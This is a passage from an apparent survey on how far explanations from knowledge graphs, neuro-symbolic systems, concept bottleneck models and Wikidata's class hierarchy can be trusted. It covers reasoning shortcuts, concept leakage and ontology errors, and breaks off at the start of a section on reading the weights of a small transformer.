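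Canedo also kept the facts on the path to the answer and replaced all the others with unrelated facts. The average score changed by only 0.003. This is encouraging for displayed paths because it suggests that facts off the path have little effect on whether an answer is right. This result contrasts with Terrenzi and colleagues' conclusion, but their agent had to search for its facts, while Canedo's models received them.

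Canedo's wrong facts were usually unrelated to the question. In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made changes that bear more directly on the question, altering the graphs for 4,028 multiple-choice questions. One example asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The original graph leads from Paris to France to the euro. One altered version leads to the French franc, and another lacks the link that completes the path. The options include both currencies and "insufficient information to answer".

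With the original graph, a system that always consulted it chose the right answer 60.9 per cent of the time. When the answer in the graph was altered, the system chose the altered answer only 42.4 per cent of the time. The difference suggests that what the system learned in training often overrides the graph, but memory can't explain all of the other 57.6 per cent, because the system also missed many questions when graph and memory agreed. When a link was missing, it chose "insufficient information" 54.6 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate how well the system detects missing links, since about 99 per cent of those graphs contained the words "Unknown entity", an obvious hint.

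Pham and colleagues then added a small network that marked how relevant each fact was to the question. The marks raised accuracy from 62.8 to 69.0 per cent with the original graph, but lowered it from 55.4 to 47.4 per cent when a link was missing. Facts about Paris and France are still relevant when the graph does not give the currency, and marking them apparently made the language model more likely to answer anyway. A system that shows users its highest-scoring path can likewise present a path that is relevant but not enough to support the answer. A separate check for sufficient support raised accuracy on the incomplete graphs to 67.9 per cent, but also made the system refuse some questions it could have answered.

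How strongly a graph influences an answer depends on what other information the model has. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) gave a language model a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others, and asked whether a hypothesis was true. Replacing the graph with a different valid one changed 173 of 192 answers to match the new graph. Writing the same graph differently changed only two answers. When the model could also read the original description of the problem, which contradicted the new graph, only 28.1 per cent of the answers changed to match the new graph.

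Questions about well-known facts probably resemble the second situation, with the model's training replacing the original description. A path about a famous person or a capital city may have little influence even if it is accurate, whereas the same model could depend completely on a graph of a company's private records. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models often fell back on their training after a single edge was changed, even on two-step questions. At other times they relied too heavily on the changed fact. Simple additional training did not reliably fix either problem, and sometimes damaged what the models already knew.

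### Letting the graph compute the answer

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using the language model only to translate the question into a formal query, which a conventional program then runs on the graph. The step from the query to the answer then has the same guarantee as a hand-built graph with an inference engine. Luo and colleagues' *Reasoning on Graphs* lists one such system, from 2022, that had a higher F1 score on WebQSP than its own method, 0.76 against 0.71. On the harder questions, though, the best F1 score it lists for this approach is 0.37, against 0.56 for its own method. A badly formed query also returns nothing.

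The translation can also be wrong in a way that the path does not show. If a question about who Niall Ferguson's wife is were translated into a query for the other parent of his child, the query would run exactly as written and return the right name. For a man whose child's other parent is not his wife, the same query would return the wrong name, even though every fact in the path is true.

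## Do concepts keep their intended meaning when a network learns to detect them?

In neuro-symbolic systems, a neural network supplies the facts by recognising named concepts in raw input, such as a camera image, and fixed rules derive an answer from them. A driving system might use this rule:

*IF there is a pedestrian or a red light, THEN stop.*

Suppose the network gives a red light in the image a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system stops with a probability of 0.92. DeepProbLog, one of the best-known neuro-symbolic systems, calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts from which the rules derive it, which here also gives 0.92.

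Engineers rarely tell the network which images contain a pedestrian, because annotating concepts is expensive. They usually supply only the right answers, "stop" or "go", and training adjusts the weights until the rules produce those answers. Whoever wrote the rules chose the names "pedestrian" and "red light", but this kind of training doesn't require the network to use them as intended.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

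The simplest example uses the rule "output is A xor B", where xor means that exactly one of the two is 1. A network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and learns only from the correct outputs. Suppose it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits on the page | Digits the network reports | Correct output | System's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
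| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system produces the right output every time even though the network misidentifies every digit. More training data would not expose the mistake, because the table already covers every possible case.

In their review *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a driving system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. It still stops whenever it should, because both are reasons to stop. But when a pedestrian steps into an empty road, the system gives a red light as its reason for stopping. They call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the answers are accurate and obey the rules but the concepts do not have their intended meanings.

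The system's trace is still faithful, and an intervention test would support this, because the car would drive on if someone switched off the concept named "red light". But the wrong fact here leads to the right answer, so people are less likely to notice it than the error of placing Arica in Peru, which leads to a wrong answer.

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. If engineers reuse the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could keep driving when people are in the road. Engineers could prove mathematically that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is on, but the proof would not cover real pedestrians that the network classifies as something else.

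A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian can never break the rule "IF there is a pedestrian, THEN stop."

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that a network can learn shortcuts even when training fully succeeds. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the correct answers as probable as possible. A shortcut can reach that maximum just as the intended solution does, so the training objective doesn't favor either one.

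To make this exact, let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β(c) the answer that the rules derive from a combination c. The network is optimal if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The intended solution, α(g) = g, always meets this condition. Any other α that meets it is a shortcut.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a simple way to count the solutions when the training data contain every combination and the network is flexible enough to learn any α. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can report each of them as any of the n without changing that answer, which allows nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying these numbers over all the answers gives the total:

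- For A xor B, two combinations lead to each answer, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 solutions.
- For the driving rule, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27.
- For the xor of three digits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

Only one solution in each total is the intended one. The totals count only networks that always report the same combination of concepts for the same situation. Other networks may split probability between combinations, for example by giving two of them one half each. For systems like DeepProbLog, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues prove that every optimal network is a mixture of the counted solutions, provided that each input has definite concepts and each combination of concepts has one correct answer. Under these conditions, if the count is one, an optimal network must have learned the intended concepts.

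The number of shortcuts depends on four conditions, of which the rules matter most. If the output were 2A + B instead of A xor B, each combination of A and B would give a different answer and there would be no shortcuts. The training data matter too. If a network learns to read digits only from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 fixes the value of 5, then 4 and 3, and finally 2. The other two conditions are the training objective, which can reward more than correct answers, and the design of the network, which limits the mappings it can learn.

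*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the driving rule unchanged, just as swapping the sprinkler and the rain leaves the graph without names unchanged. The network therefore cannot learn from correct answers which concept is which.

### The gap between answers and concepts

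Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested whether possible shortcuts occur in practice by training three kinds of neuro-symbolic system. They used DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, the last two of which penalise a network during training for breaking the rules. On the xor of three digits, they collected 30 nearly optimal networks of each kind, and all 90 had learned shortcuts. On adding two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 per cent of networks had learned shortcuts, even though the training data contained every pair of digits.

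They then scored answers and concepts separately on harder tasks, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 of the 100 pairs in training | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Same | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Same | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with concept annotations | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

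In the adding task, each training pair had either two even digits or two odd ones. A network could therefore read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get the sums right. For example, 4 + 8 and 9 + 3 both equal 12. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10 for concepts, so scores near zero suggest that the networks consistently gave digits the wrong names.

The driving task used real street scenes, 21 concepts and four possible actions. Shortcuts cannot fully explain its low concept score, because the score reached only 60.5 even with annotations, some of which were poor. The difference of about 21 points between the versions with and without annotations is a better estimate of the shortcuts' effect. The version with annotations also scored about 3 points lower on answers, so an engineer who compared only the answers would have chosen the version with worse concepts.

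### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Like these systems, a concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then uses them to reach an answer, but it learns the second step from data instead of taking fixed rules from a person. Engineers usually train it on examples labeled with the concepts. A model that identifies birds might score "black wings" and "medium size", then combine the scores in a weighted sum for each species. If the model gets a concept wrong, a user can correct that concept and see whether the answer changes.

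Annotations make a complete swap of meanings unlikely, but a concept's score can still carry extra information about the answer, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the model scores "black wings" at 0.97 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the second step can use the difference to tell the species apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps a model predict that a person is male.

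Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) credits two experimental studies from 2021 with drawing attention to the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image affected each concept's score and found that a score could be accurate without depending only on the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded concept scores can give the second step information about other concepts or about the answer. Another test lets a model use only concepts that are irrelevant to the task. If the model still answers well, the scores must contain information not described by the concepts' names.

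*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage with information theory. For a concept whose true value is c and whose predicted score is ĉ, and for a correct answer y, the leakage is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. Leakage is above zero when the predicted score reduces that uncertainty more than the true concept does.

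The clearest evidence comes from *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), which tested six concept bottleneck models on several sets of images. One set had 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, all of them object parts. A model given the true concepts as yes-or-no values identified only about 12 per cent of the objects. Three models that used graded scores identified 71 to 75 per cent, and detected the concepts with 98 or 99 per cent accuracy. Most of their success must therefore have come from information outside the 40 named concepts, so a list of those concepts could not have explained their answers.

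Rounding every score to yes or no almost eliminates leakage, but the three models that did this identified only 9 or 10 per cent of the objects. On images of birds, with a richer list of concepts, they identified 72 or 73 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an ordinary neural network. So how much accuracy is lost by preventing leakage depends on how complete the list of concepts is.

Even when a model predicts concepts accurately and without leakage, it may rely on the wrong part of an image. On the bird images, only 26 to 40 per cent of the evidence for a concept came from the part of the bird that it described. Another way of tracing the evidence gave 53 to 68 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the method. Alshami and colleagues also tested the models on artificial bird images in which one attribute had been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28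 to 34 per cent of the time, which was worse than chance. The models may have learned to recognise the species and then report the attributes it usually has.

A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a model with a leakage score of only 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model. The first model's concepts carried no extra information because it predicted the answer directly from the image, without using them.

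Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. In one experiment, two models identified birds using 22 named concepts, and one of them also had 500 unnamed units. The model with the extra units got 73.3 per cent right, and the other got 47.6 per cent. They detected the named concepts about equally accurately, and correcting concepts still improved the answers of the model with extra units. For each species, the two models shared an average of about 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, almost as many as two training runs of the model without extra units shared.

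This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond to its concepts as a user would expect. But the extra 26 percentage points came from unnamed units, so for many birds the named concepts cannot be the full explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial and still considers them useful, which seems reasonable for identifying birds but less so for refusing loans.

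### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to annotate the concepts, but a few annotations may not be enough. The formulas that Marconato, Teso and Passerini derived show how many solutions remain for the xor of three digits, which has eight combinations of concepts:

| Remedy | Solutions that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 65,536 |
| Annotating two combinations, one for each answer | 4,096 |
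| Reconstruction | 576 |
| Annotating six combinations, three for each answer | 16 |
| Annotating six combinations and reconstruction | 1 |

In the worst case, engineers must annotate nearly every combination of concepts, and each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. The 21 concepts in the driving task allow about two million, although its rules exclude many of them. Engineers could use a large pretrained model for the annotation, but Marconato, Morettin and colleagues warn that such models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

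*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gets much more from each annotation. Its networks classify a new image by how close its internal representation is to those of annotated examples. With one annotated example per concept, the concept score rose from 4 to 96 on a version of the even-and-odd adding task and from 25 to 94 on a logic task. The method relies on images of the same concept forming a cluster, which is easier with handwritten digits than with concepts that have no typical appearance.

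Reconstruction needs no annotations. Engineers train a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts, which makes the first network less likely to give two different digits the same name. Reconstruction doesn't prevent swaps, since an image of a 0 can be rebuilt just as well from a concept named "1". On the adding task with even and odd pairs, reconstruction alone left concept scores at 0.1 or lower. Rebuilding a street scene is also much harder than rebuilding a digit.

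Training a network on several tasks at once helps it learn the intended concepts when each task rules out misreadings that the others allow. With training data that covered only a few pairs of digits, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues got concept scores of about 0 from addition alone and between 38 and 78 from multiplication alone. Training on both raised the scores above 98. The choice of tasks matters, because a network that learns the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 and also whether the first digit is larger can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. For the driving system, the ambulance rule would be a useful second task because it treats pedestrians and red lights differently, but someone would have to collect enough emergency scenes with the right action for each.

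Engineers can also limit what the network can learn, for example by making it read each digit separately. This reduced the share of networks with shortcuts to zero on the xor of three digits and on addition with every pair. For A xor B, using the same network to read each digit separately would still leave one of the 15 shortcuts, the one that swaps 0 and 1. That shortcut fails with three digits because swapping them all changes the output. In the even-and-odd task, all the networks read the digits separately and still learned shortcuts. In a street scene, another program would first have to find the separate objects, and it could make mistakes.

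Combining remedies often works better than using one alone, but not reliably. In the even-and-odd task, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1 with only annotations, only reconstruction, or only a penalty for using some digits more often than others. With all three, it reached 96.2. Semantic Loss scored only 47.2 with the same combination.

When shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which concepts are uncertain. A method called bears trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, to give the right answers while using different concepts. One may mistake pedestrians for red lights and another may do the reverse, while both recognise green lights. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. This warns users and shows engineers which concepts to annotate first, but it doesn't correct the concepts. A newer method,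 NeSyDM, needs only one network.

Ordinary systems cannot easily express this kind of doubt, because they usually treat concepts as independent once the image is given. Suppose the digits on the page are 1 and 0, and the network cannot tell which is which. It should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of one half each. If it gives each digit an independent one-half chance of being 1, all four pairs get a probability of one quarter, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", which lead to the wrong output. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the network towards a confident choice between "1, 0" and "0, 1", even if that choice is wrong.

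Renaming the concepts after training takes less effort than any of these, but it works only if the network has swapped the concepts with one another. If the network labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", renaming can't separate them. When a system also learns its rules, as a concept bottleneck model does, it can learn the wrong rules even if its concepts are accurate.

### Graphs filled by cameras and graphs filled by people

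Suppose a neural network uses a city's cameras to add triples such as "crossing 12 – has – red light" to a knowledge graph. Each triple looks just like one a person typed, and an inference engine treats it the same way. The engine's guarantee covers only what happens after the triple enters the graph. Whether "red light" keeps its intended meaning depends on how the network learned the concept, so a reader needs to know whether engineers annotated red lights directly or trained the network only on the right action. The reader also needs the network's accuracy for each concept, including on combinations that were rare or absent in training, such as a pedestrian at a green light.

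Storing only the triple, without the network's score, prevents extra information from leaking through the score's decimals, as rounding does in a concept bottleneck model. But it can make answers worse if the list of concepts is incomplete, and it does not fix swapped meanings.

None of this applies to facts that people enter by hand. Someone who records that Santiago is in Chile relies on what the words mean, and no training process adjusts the entry until the answers come out right. People make mistakes, and different editors may use the same name differently. But nothing selects their mistakes for producing correct answers, so a wrong country for Santiago is likely to show up eventually as a flight in the wrong category.

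## Do stated meanings hold when many people use and edit a graph?

Suppose three people add routes to the flight graph. One enters only non-stop flights. Another enters any journey with a single flight number, even if the plane lands on the way. The third copies an old timetable. All three label their edges "flight", so an inference engine treats their triples alike. A traveller who reads the chain from Arica to Santiago can't tell which kind of flight each edge means.

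In practice, four things determine what a node or an edge means: its name, its documentation, the formal rules that apply to it, and the way people use it. These usually agree when one person builds a small graph, but they can conflict in a shared one. For example, the name may be "flight" and the documentation may specify non-stop services, but no rule checks for stops and half the routes have one. People cause this mismatch, usually without noticing, whereas a neural network can lose the meaning of a label in training because a wrong concept still gives the right answer.

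### One edge, several meanings

Woods described the problem in *What's in a Link* (1975), when semantic networks were still fairly new. The paper gives the example of a node with one edge to TELEPHONE and another to BLACK. The same drawing could represent the idea of a black telephone, without claiming that one exists, or it could state that telephones are black, without making clear whether that means all telephones or only some.

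Two edges from one node can also need different treatment. John's node might have an edge HEIGHT to "6 feet" and an edge HIT to Mary. The first means that John's height is 6 feet, but the second means that John hit Mary, not that "the hit of John is Mary". A program needs some indication that the edges differ in type, and Woods objected to leaving this to the reader's intuition. Even HEIGHT changes its meaning if someone enters "John's height is greater than 6 feet", because the edge then leads to a condition on the height instead of the height itself. In *Meaning and Links*, Woods later applied the same ideas to tables, records and the objects of programming languages.

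The "is a" edge has caused the most trouble. Of the four uses below, the first three come from Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of large-scale conceptual disarray in multi-level taxonomies in Wikidata*, and the fourth comes from Sowa.

| Statement | What "is a" means here | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth is a planet | One thing belongs to a class | The Earth has the properties that all planets have |
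| A terrestrial planet is a planet | One class lies inside another | Whatever is a terrestrial planet is a planet |
| "Terrestrial planet" is an astronomical object type | A class belongs to a class of classes | Nothing about the Earth, which is not a type |
| A royal elephant is an elephant | One class lies inside another, with exceptions | Clyde, a royal elephant, is an elephant, but need not be grey |

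Ronald Brachman's *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) lists the common meanings of the "is a" edge and notes that systems that look very similar can use different ones. Brachman proposed splitting "is a" into its separate meanings and giving each its own edge.

### How a person becomes a profession

Wikidata partly follows that advice. Its editors use "instance of" for the first and third rows of the table and "subclass of" for the second. But *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) explains that neither edge has a formal definition. Editors rely on short descriptions and a general agreement about what the edges mean. Wikidata also doesn't work out the consequences of a new statement, so an editor who picks the wrong edge may see no sign of the mistake.

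Suppose an editor wants to record that some kind of scientific work is a profession and chooses "subclass of" where "instance of" belongs. Brasileiro, Almeida and colleagues (2016), in *Applying a Multi-Level Modeling Theory to Assess Taxonomic Hierarchies in Wikidata*, found the result of a mix-up like this in the entry for Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. The reasoning chain runs:

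- Tim Berners-Lee is an instance of computer scientist.
- Computer scientist is, by way of other classes, a subclass of profession.
- An instance of a class is also an instance of every class above it.
- Therefore Tim Berners-Lee is an instance of profession.

The first two steps match what the graph contained, and the third is the standard meaning of "subclass of". The trace is faithful, but most readers will reject the conclusion because they know what a profession is. Many of those readers would have no reason to doubt a similar chain about enzymes.

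Brasileiro and colleagues look for such errors by sorting everything into levels. For example, the individual lion Cecil is an instance of "lion", which is an instance of "species", which is an instance of "taxonomic rank". An "instance of" edge always goes up one level, while a "subclass of" edge stays on the same level, so nothing can be both an instance and a subclass of the same class. A program can search for violations of this rule by checking only the edges.

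In January 2016, 15,177 of the 17,819 Wikidata classes in hierarchies with more than one level of classes, or 85 per cent, were involved in this error. The search found 14,320 pairs in which one item was both an instance and a subclass of the other. By September 2020, Dadalto and colleagues counted 2,035,434 such pairs. They identify large automated imports as one cause, and biology is among the worst-affected subjects.

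Ordinary language is another cause, because it can use the same word for a particular thing and for a class. "The book is on the table" contains six words, or five if both uses of "the" count as one. Similarly, French is a particular language with a certain number of speakers, but it also looks like a class of languages because it has varieties such as American French. Wikidata listed it as both. In May 2023 it listed 7,062 items under "language" both ways, including "fictional language". Treating "fictional language" as a particular language is clearly a mistake, because Klingon has a writing system but the class of fictional languages does not.

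Some overlap between classes is legitimate, however. Doğan and Patel-Schneider, who have also criticized Wikidata's errors, defend its practice of classifying the same thing in several ways at once in *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design* (2025). A human, for example, can be both a concrete object and an individual (as opposed to a collective). Older classification schemes usually start with a single division, such as physical versus abstract, and fit everything else beneath it. Wikidata's editors can add a new division without rebuilding the rest, which suits a project with many contributors.

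Doğan and Patel-Schneider also acknowledge that editors apply these divisions inconsistently. For example, Wikidata's "painting" is neither abstract nor concrete. By convention, each person is now an instance only of "human", and a separate edge gives the person's occupation. This keeps people distinct from professions. But Wikidata also has a class called "plumber", and nothing connects it to people whose occupation is plumber. Someone who doesn't know the convention and asks for all instances of "plumber" will miss these people, even though the graph records their occupation.

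### One node for two things, two nodes for one

Some nodes have two meanings because their names are ambiguous. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) report in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* that many editors judge a class's meaning almost entirely from its label. "Food waste" can mean food that was thrown away or the act of wasting it. Some editors had the first meaning in mind and others the second, so the class ended up under both "concrete object" and "abstract entity".

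Wikidata lists these two classes as disjoint, meaning nothing can belong to both. In August 2024, its disjointness statements had about 10 million violations. Most followed from errors higher in the class hierarchy. For example, every subclass and instance of "food waste" inherits its contradiction. Counting only the highest class in each conflict left 14,480 cases, and 10,656 came from "gene". Some editors had used "gene" for a sequence of bases, which is information, and others for the molecule that carries the sequence.

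Doğan and Patel-Schneider propose removing the links that make "gene" abstract, which would clear all 10,656 cases. They also say that the sequence and the molecule should have separate nodes. Separate nodes matter because deleting the links would remove the contradictions but leave any statements by people who meant the sequence. The graph would then pass the check even though "gene" still had two uses.

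Editors can also use two nodes for one thing. Woods gives the classic philosophical example of the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. A Babylonian astronomer could know both names without knowing that they referred to the same object, so a graph of the astronomer's knowledge needs both nodes. Once someone discovers that they are the same, the graph needs an edge to record it.

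OWL provides a link called owl:sameAs, which publishers can use to connect their graphs by stating that two nodes stand for the same thing. Everything true of one node must then be true of the other. The link applies in both directions, and it carries through a chain, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Suppose one publisher uses it to join the city of Santiago to the region around it, and another uses it to join that region to the regional government. Each publisher may have meant only that the two things were closely related, but a reasoning engine will conclude that the city is the government. If the city is recorded as having flights to Lima, the engine will conclude that the government has them too.

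Longer chains make this worse. If ten names for the city and ten names for the government each form a correct group, a single wrong link between the groups produces 100 false identities, one for each pair. The engine then copies every fact about the city or the government to all 20 names.

A chain of subclass edges can lead to a false conclusion even when each edge seems right. Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) observe in *WiCleanData* that "book" is reasonably a subclass of "communications media", but following the edges upwards leads to "state", which is not a sensible class for books. Each edge may depend on a slightly different sense of the words, so someone who checks the edges one at a time could approve them all and miss the error.

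### Codes and names that outlast their meanings

The errors so far can all occur in a single version of a graph, but meanings can also change between versions, which researchers call concept drift. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) mentions two tools for measuring it, SemaDrift and OntoDrift.

A code's meaning can also change suddenly and deliberately. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. In the ninth revision, V10 meant a personal history of cancer, but in the tenth it means that a cyclist was hurt in a collision with a pedestrian or an animal. If a program combined records from both periods without converting the codes, it could infer that a cancer survivor had been in a bicycle accident. The documentation for each revision is clear, so the reader mainly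 needs to know which one applies. Including the revision with every code in a trace would prevent this mistake.

Gradual changes are harder to handle because they have no single date. If editors gradually start entering flights with stops, the meaning in use changes while the name and documentation stay the same. A researcher can reconstruct the change from old versions, but a traveller who relies on the current graph gets no warning of it.

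### How much names reveal about use

Even so, names in real graphs are far from arbitrary. *Are Names Meaningful?* (De Rooij, Beek and colleagues, 2016) measured how much meaning names carry in 544,504 public datasets. These names are web addresses, which the formal standard treats as arbitrary symbols. One of the paper's examples in effect applies McDermott's renaming test by replacing the names in a small graph about a tent for sale in a shop with strings such as "jufn1024".

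They tested whether a node's name helps predict the classes it belongs to and the kinds of edges that leave it. Suppose a shop's data describe 500 tents and 500 stores. Recording whether a node is a tent or a store takes one bit, a single yes or no. The names already supply that bit if all the tents' names begin one way and all the stores' names another, but not if the names are random.

De Rooij and colleagues compared a method that ignored names with one that grouped names by how they began, and counted the bits the second method saved. A saving of 30 bits would happen by chance less than once in a billion trials. In datasets with at least a few hundred facts, using the names usually saved more bits than chance could explain. In many datasets with over 1,000 facts, the names contained more than half of the information about a node's classes or edges, and sometimes nearly all. These are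 minimum figures, because a better method might find more.

This is good evidence that publishers use names systematically, and a reader who expects nodes with similar names to be used in similar ways will often be right. But the study measures only how consistently names are used, so a publisher who always gave dinosaurs addresses beginning with "tent" would score just as high as one whose names were accurate. Many addresses also begin with something like a folder name, which can show that a node is a shop but not which shop it is.

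The largest dataset in the study had about 130,000 facts, so the results are weak evidence about a graph the size of Wikidata. Wikidata also keeps its identifiers separate from its names. Its node for "human" is Q5, and editors can change the English label without changing that identifier. De Rooij and colleagues mention similar advice to leave words such as "draft" or "private" out of web addresses, because those words may soon stop being true.

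### Checking and repairing a shared graph

Constraints are the most common defence. For the edge "notable work", for example, Wikidata lists the classes that its subject may belong to, and a program reports any fact that breaks the rule. Peng and colleagues put the number of such violations at about 6 million in 2026. Many of the reported facts are true. For instance, Max, an animal actor, has *The Mask* as a notable work, but this fact broke the rule because the list of permitted classes was incomplete. A violation shows that the facts, the classes and the constraint are inconsistent, but a person has to decide which is wrong.

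Stricter checks flag even more problems. Zhao and Takeda repeatedly sampled 100 entities from each of six subject areas and counted any departure from a strict pattern of "instance of" and "subclass of" edges as an error. In most areas at least 40 per cent of the entities failed, and in subjects such as genetics and geography between 80 and nearly 100 per cent did. Their rules also reject harmless extra links, so they do not conclude that most of Wikidata is unreliable.

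They therefore built a second check that ranks entities by risk. A language model turns the description of an entity, and those of the classes directly above it, into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The score is

(1 − similarity between the entity and the average of its classes) × log(number of classes + 1)

and the system flags anything that scores 0.60 or more. An enzyme whose three classes all describe its chemical role scored 0.196. Nishi-Wakamatsu Station in Japan scored 1.482, because its ten classes included "junction station" and "human settlement". Part of that difference comes from the logarithm, which gives an entity with ten classes a multiplier about 1.7 times that of an entity with three. The station would be over the threshold even without this difference. The score can't distinguish a mistake from a thing with many sides, so Zhao and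 Takeda show it to editors and let them decide.

Peng and colleagues automated the decision as well. For each subclass edge, they asked three language models whether the first class was a kind of the second and whether the second was a kind of the first, and took a majority vote. If both answers were yes, the program treated the classes as equivalent and merged them. If both were no, it treated the edge as irrelevant and usually cut it. In Wikidata, for example, "film" had ended up under "condition", partly because "video work" was a subclass of "video recording", which Wikidata describes as a technique. The program cut the edge from "video work" to "video recording", which removed the path from "film" to "condition".

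The number of classes fell from 4.2 million to 35,000. Most of the loss was harmless, because 93 per cent of the original classes had no instances. The program also simplified the constraints, replacing "human" and "animal actor" with "individual animal" as the permitted subjects of "notable work", so Max now satisfies the constraint. It then deleted the facts that still broke a constraint, about 7 per cent of the total.

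Every remaining fact satisfies the constraints, but the program changed the constraints as well as the facts, and a fact can have the right type and still be false. The program also deleted facts whose subjects had no recorded class, and some of these were probably true. The models checked each edge separately, so they could not detect the bad chain from "book" to "state".

Records of where statements come from also help. Wikidata's entry for the Earth gives its age as about 4.54 billion years and notes that young-Earth creationists dispute this. Editors can also mark the statement with the best scientific support as preferred. When Doğan and Patel-Schneider had to decide whether "biological sequence" was data or a molecule, they looked it up in another ontology, chose data, and cited that ontology in the entry, so a later editor can see the reason and challenge it. But a source for a statement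 doesn't show that everyone who used the node afterwards meant the same thing by it.

Repairs made to a graph by hand can be precise, but their effects are hard to predict. In June 2024, Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 120 items that were instances of themselves, including several people. This is correct for a few very general classes, such as "entity", but 113 were wrong, and they fixed those 113 in one day. After they also broke some longer loops, the number of classes with implausibly long chains of instances (at least six levels) fell from 1,413 to 722.

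In another repair, Patel-Schneider and Doğan removed an edge that had put more than 3,000 chemical classes on two levels at once, yet the number of classes with this kind of conflict rose from 3,159 to 3,446. Other editors had been adding classes in the meantime, and a different edge, above "protein family", still put many of the chemical classes in conflict. Patel-Schneider and Doğan recommend warning editors before they save a statement that causes a problem. Wikidata's usual editing page does not do this, partly because many contributors oppose anything that makes editing harder.

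Once someone finds an error, though, they can correct it without changing the rest of the graph. Patel-Schneider and Doğan also found 591 items that were recorded as instances of individual people. For example, "Bennifer", the nickname for Jennifer Lopez and Ben Affleck as a couple, was recorded as an instance of Jennifer Lopez. One wrong statement, which made the class "Ogham Person Concept" an instance of "human", accounted for 538 of these errors. Fixing all 591 took 55 edits.

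## How far can the learned weights of a neural network be read?

People name the parts of a knowledge graph when they build it, and their use of the names may then drift. A trained neural network comes without such names, so researchers who can look up the exact value of every weight still have to find parts worth naming, work out what each part does, and check that they are right. They have largely succeeded for at least one small network.

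### A network that adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny model of the same kind as today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network learned to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles, rather than take a remainder.

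For example, on a clock with seven hours, each hour spans 51.4 degrees, so 5 is an angle of 257.1 degrees and 4 is 205.7 degrees. They add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two hours, so 5 + 4 = 2.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs a formula from school trigonometry to add two of them:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

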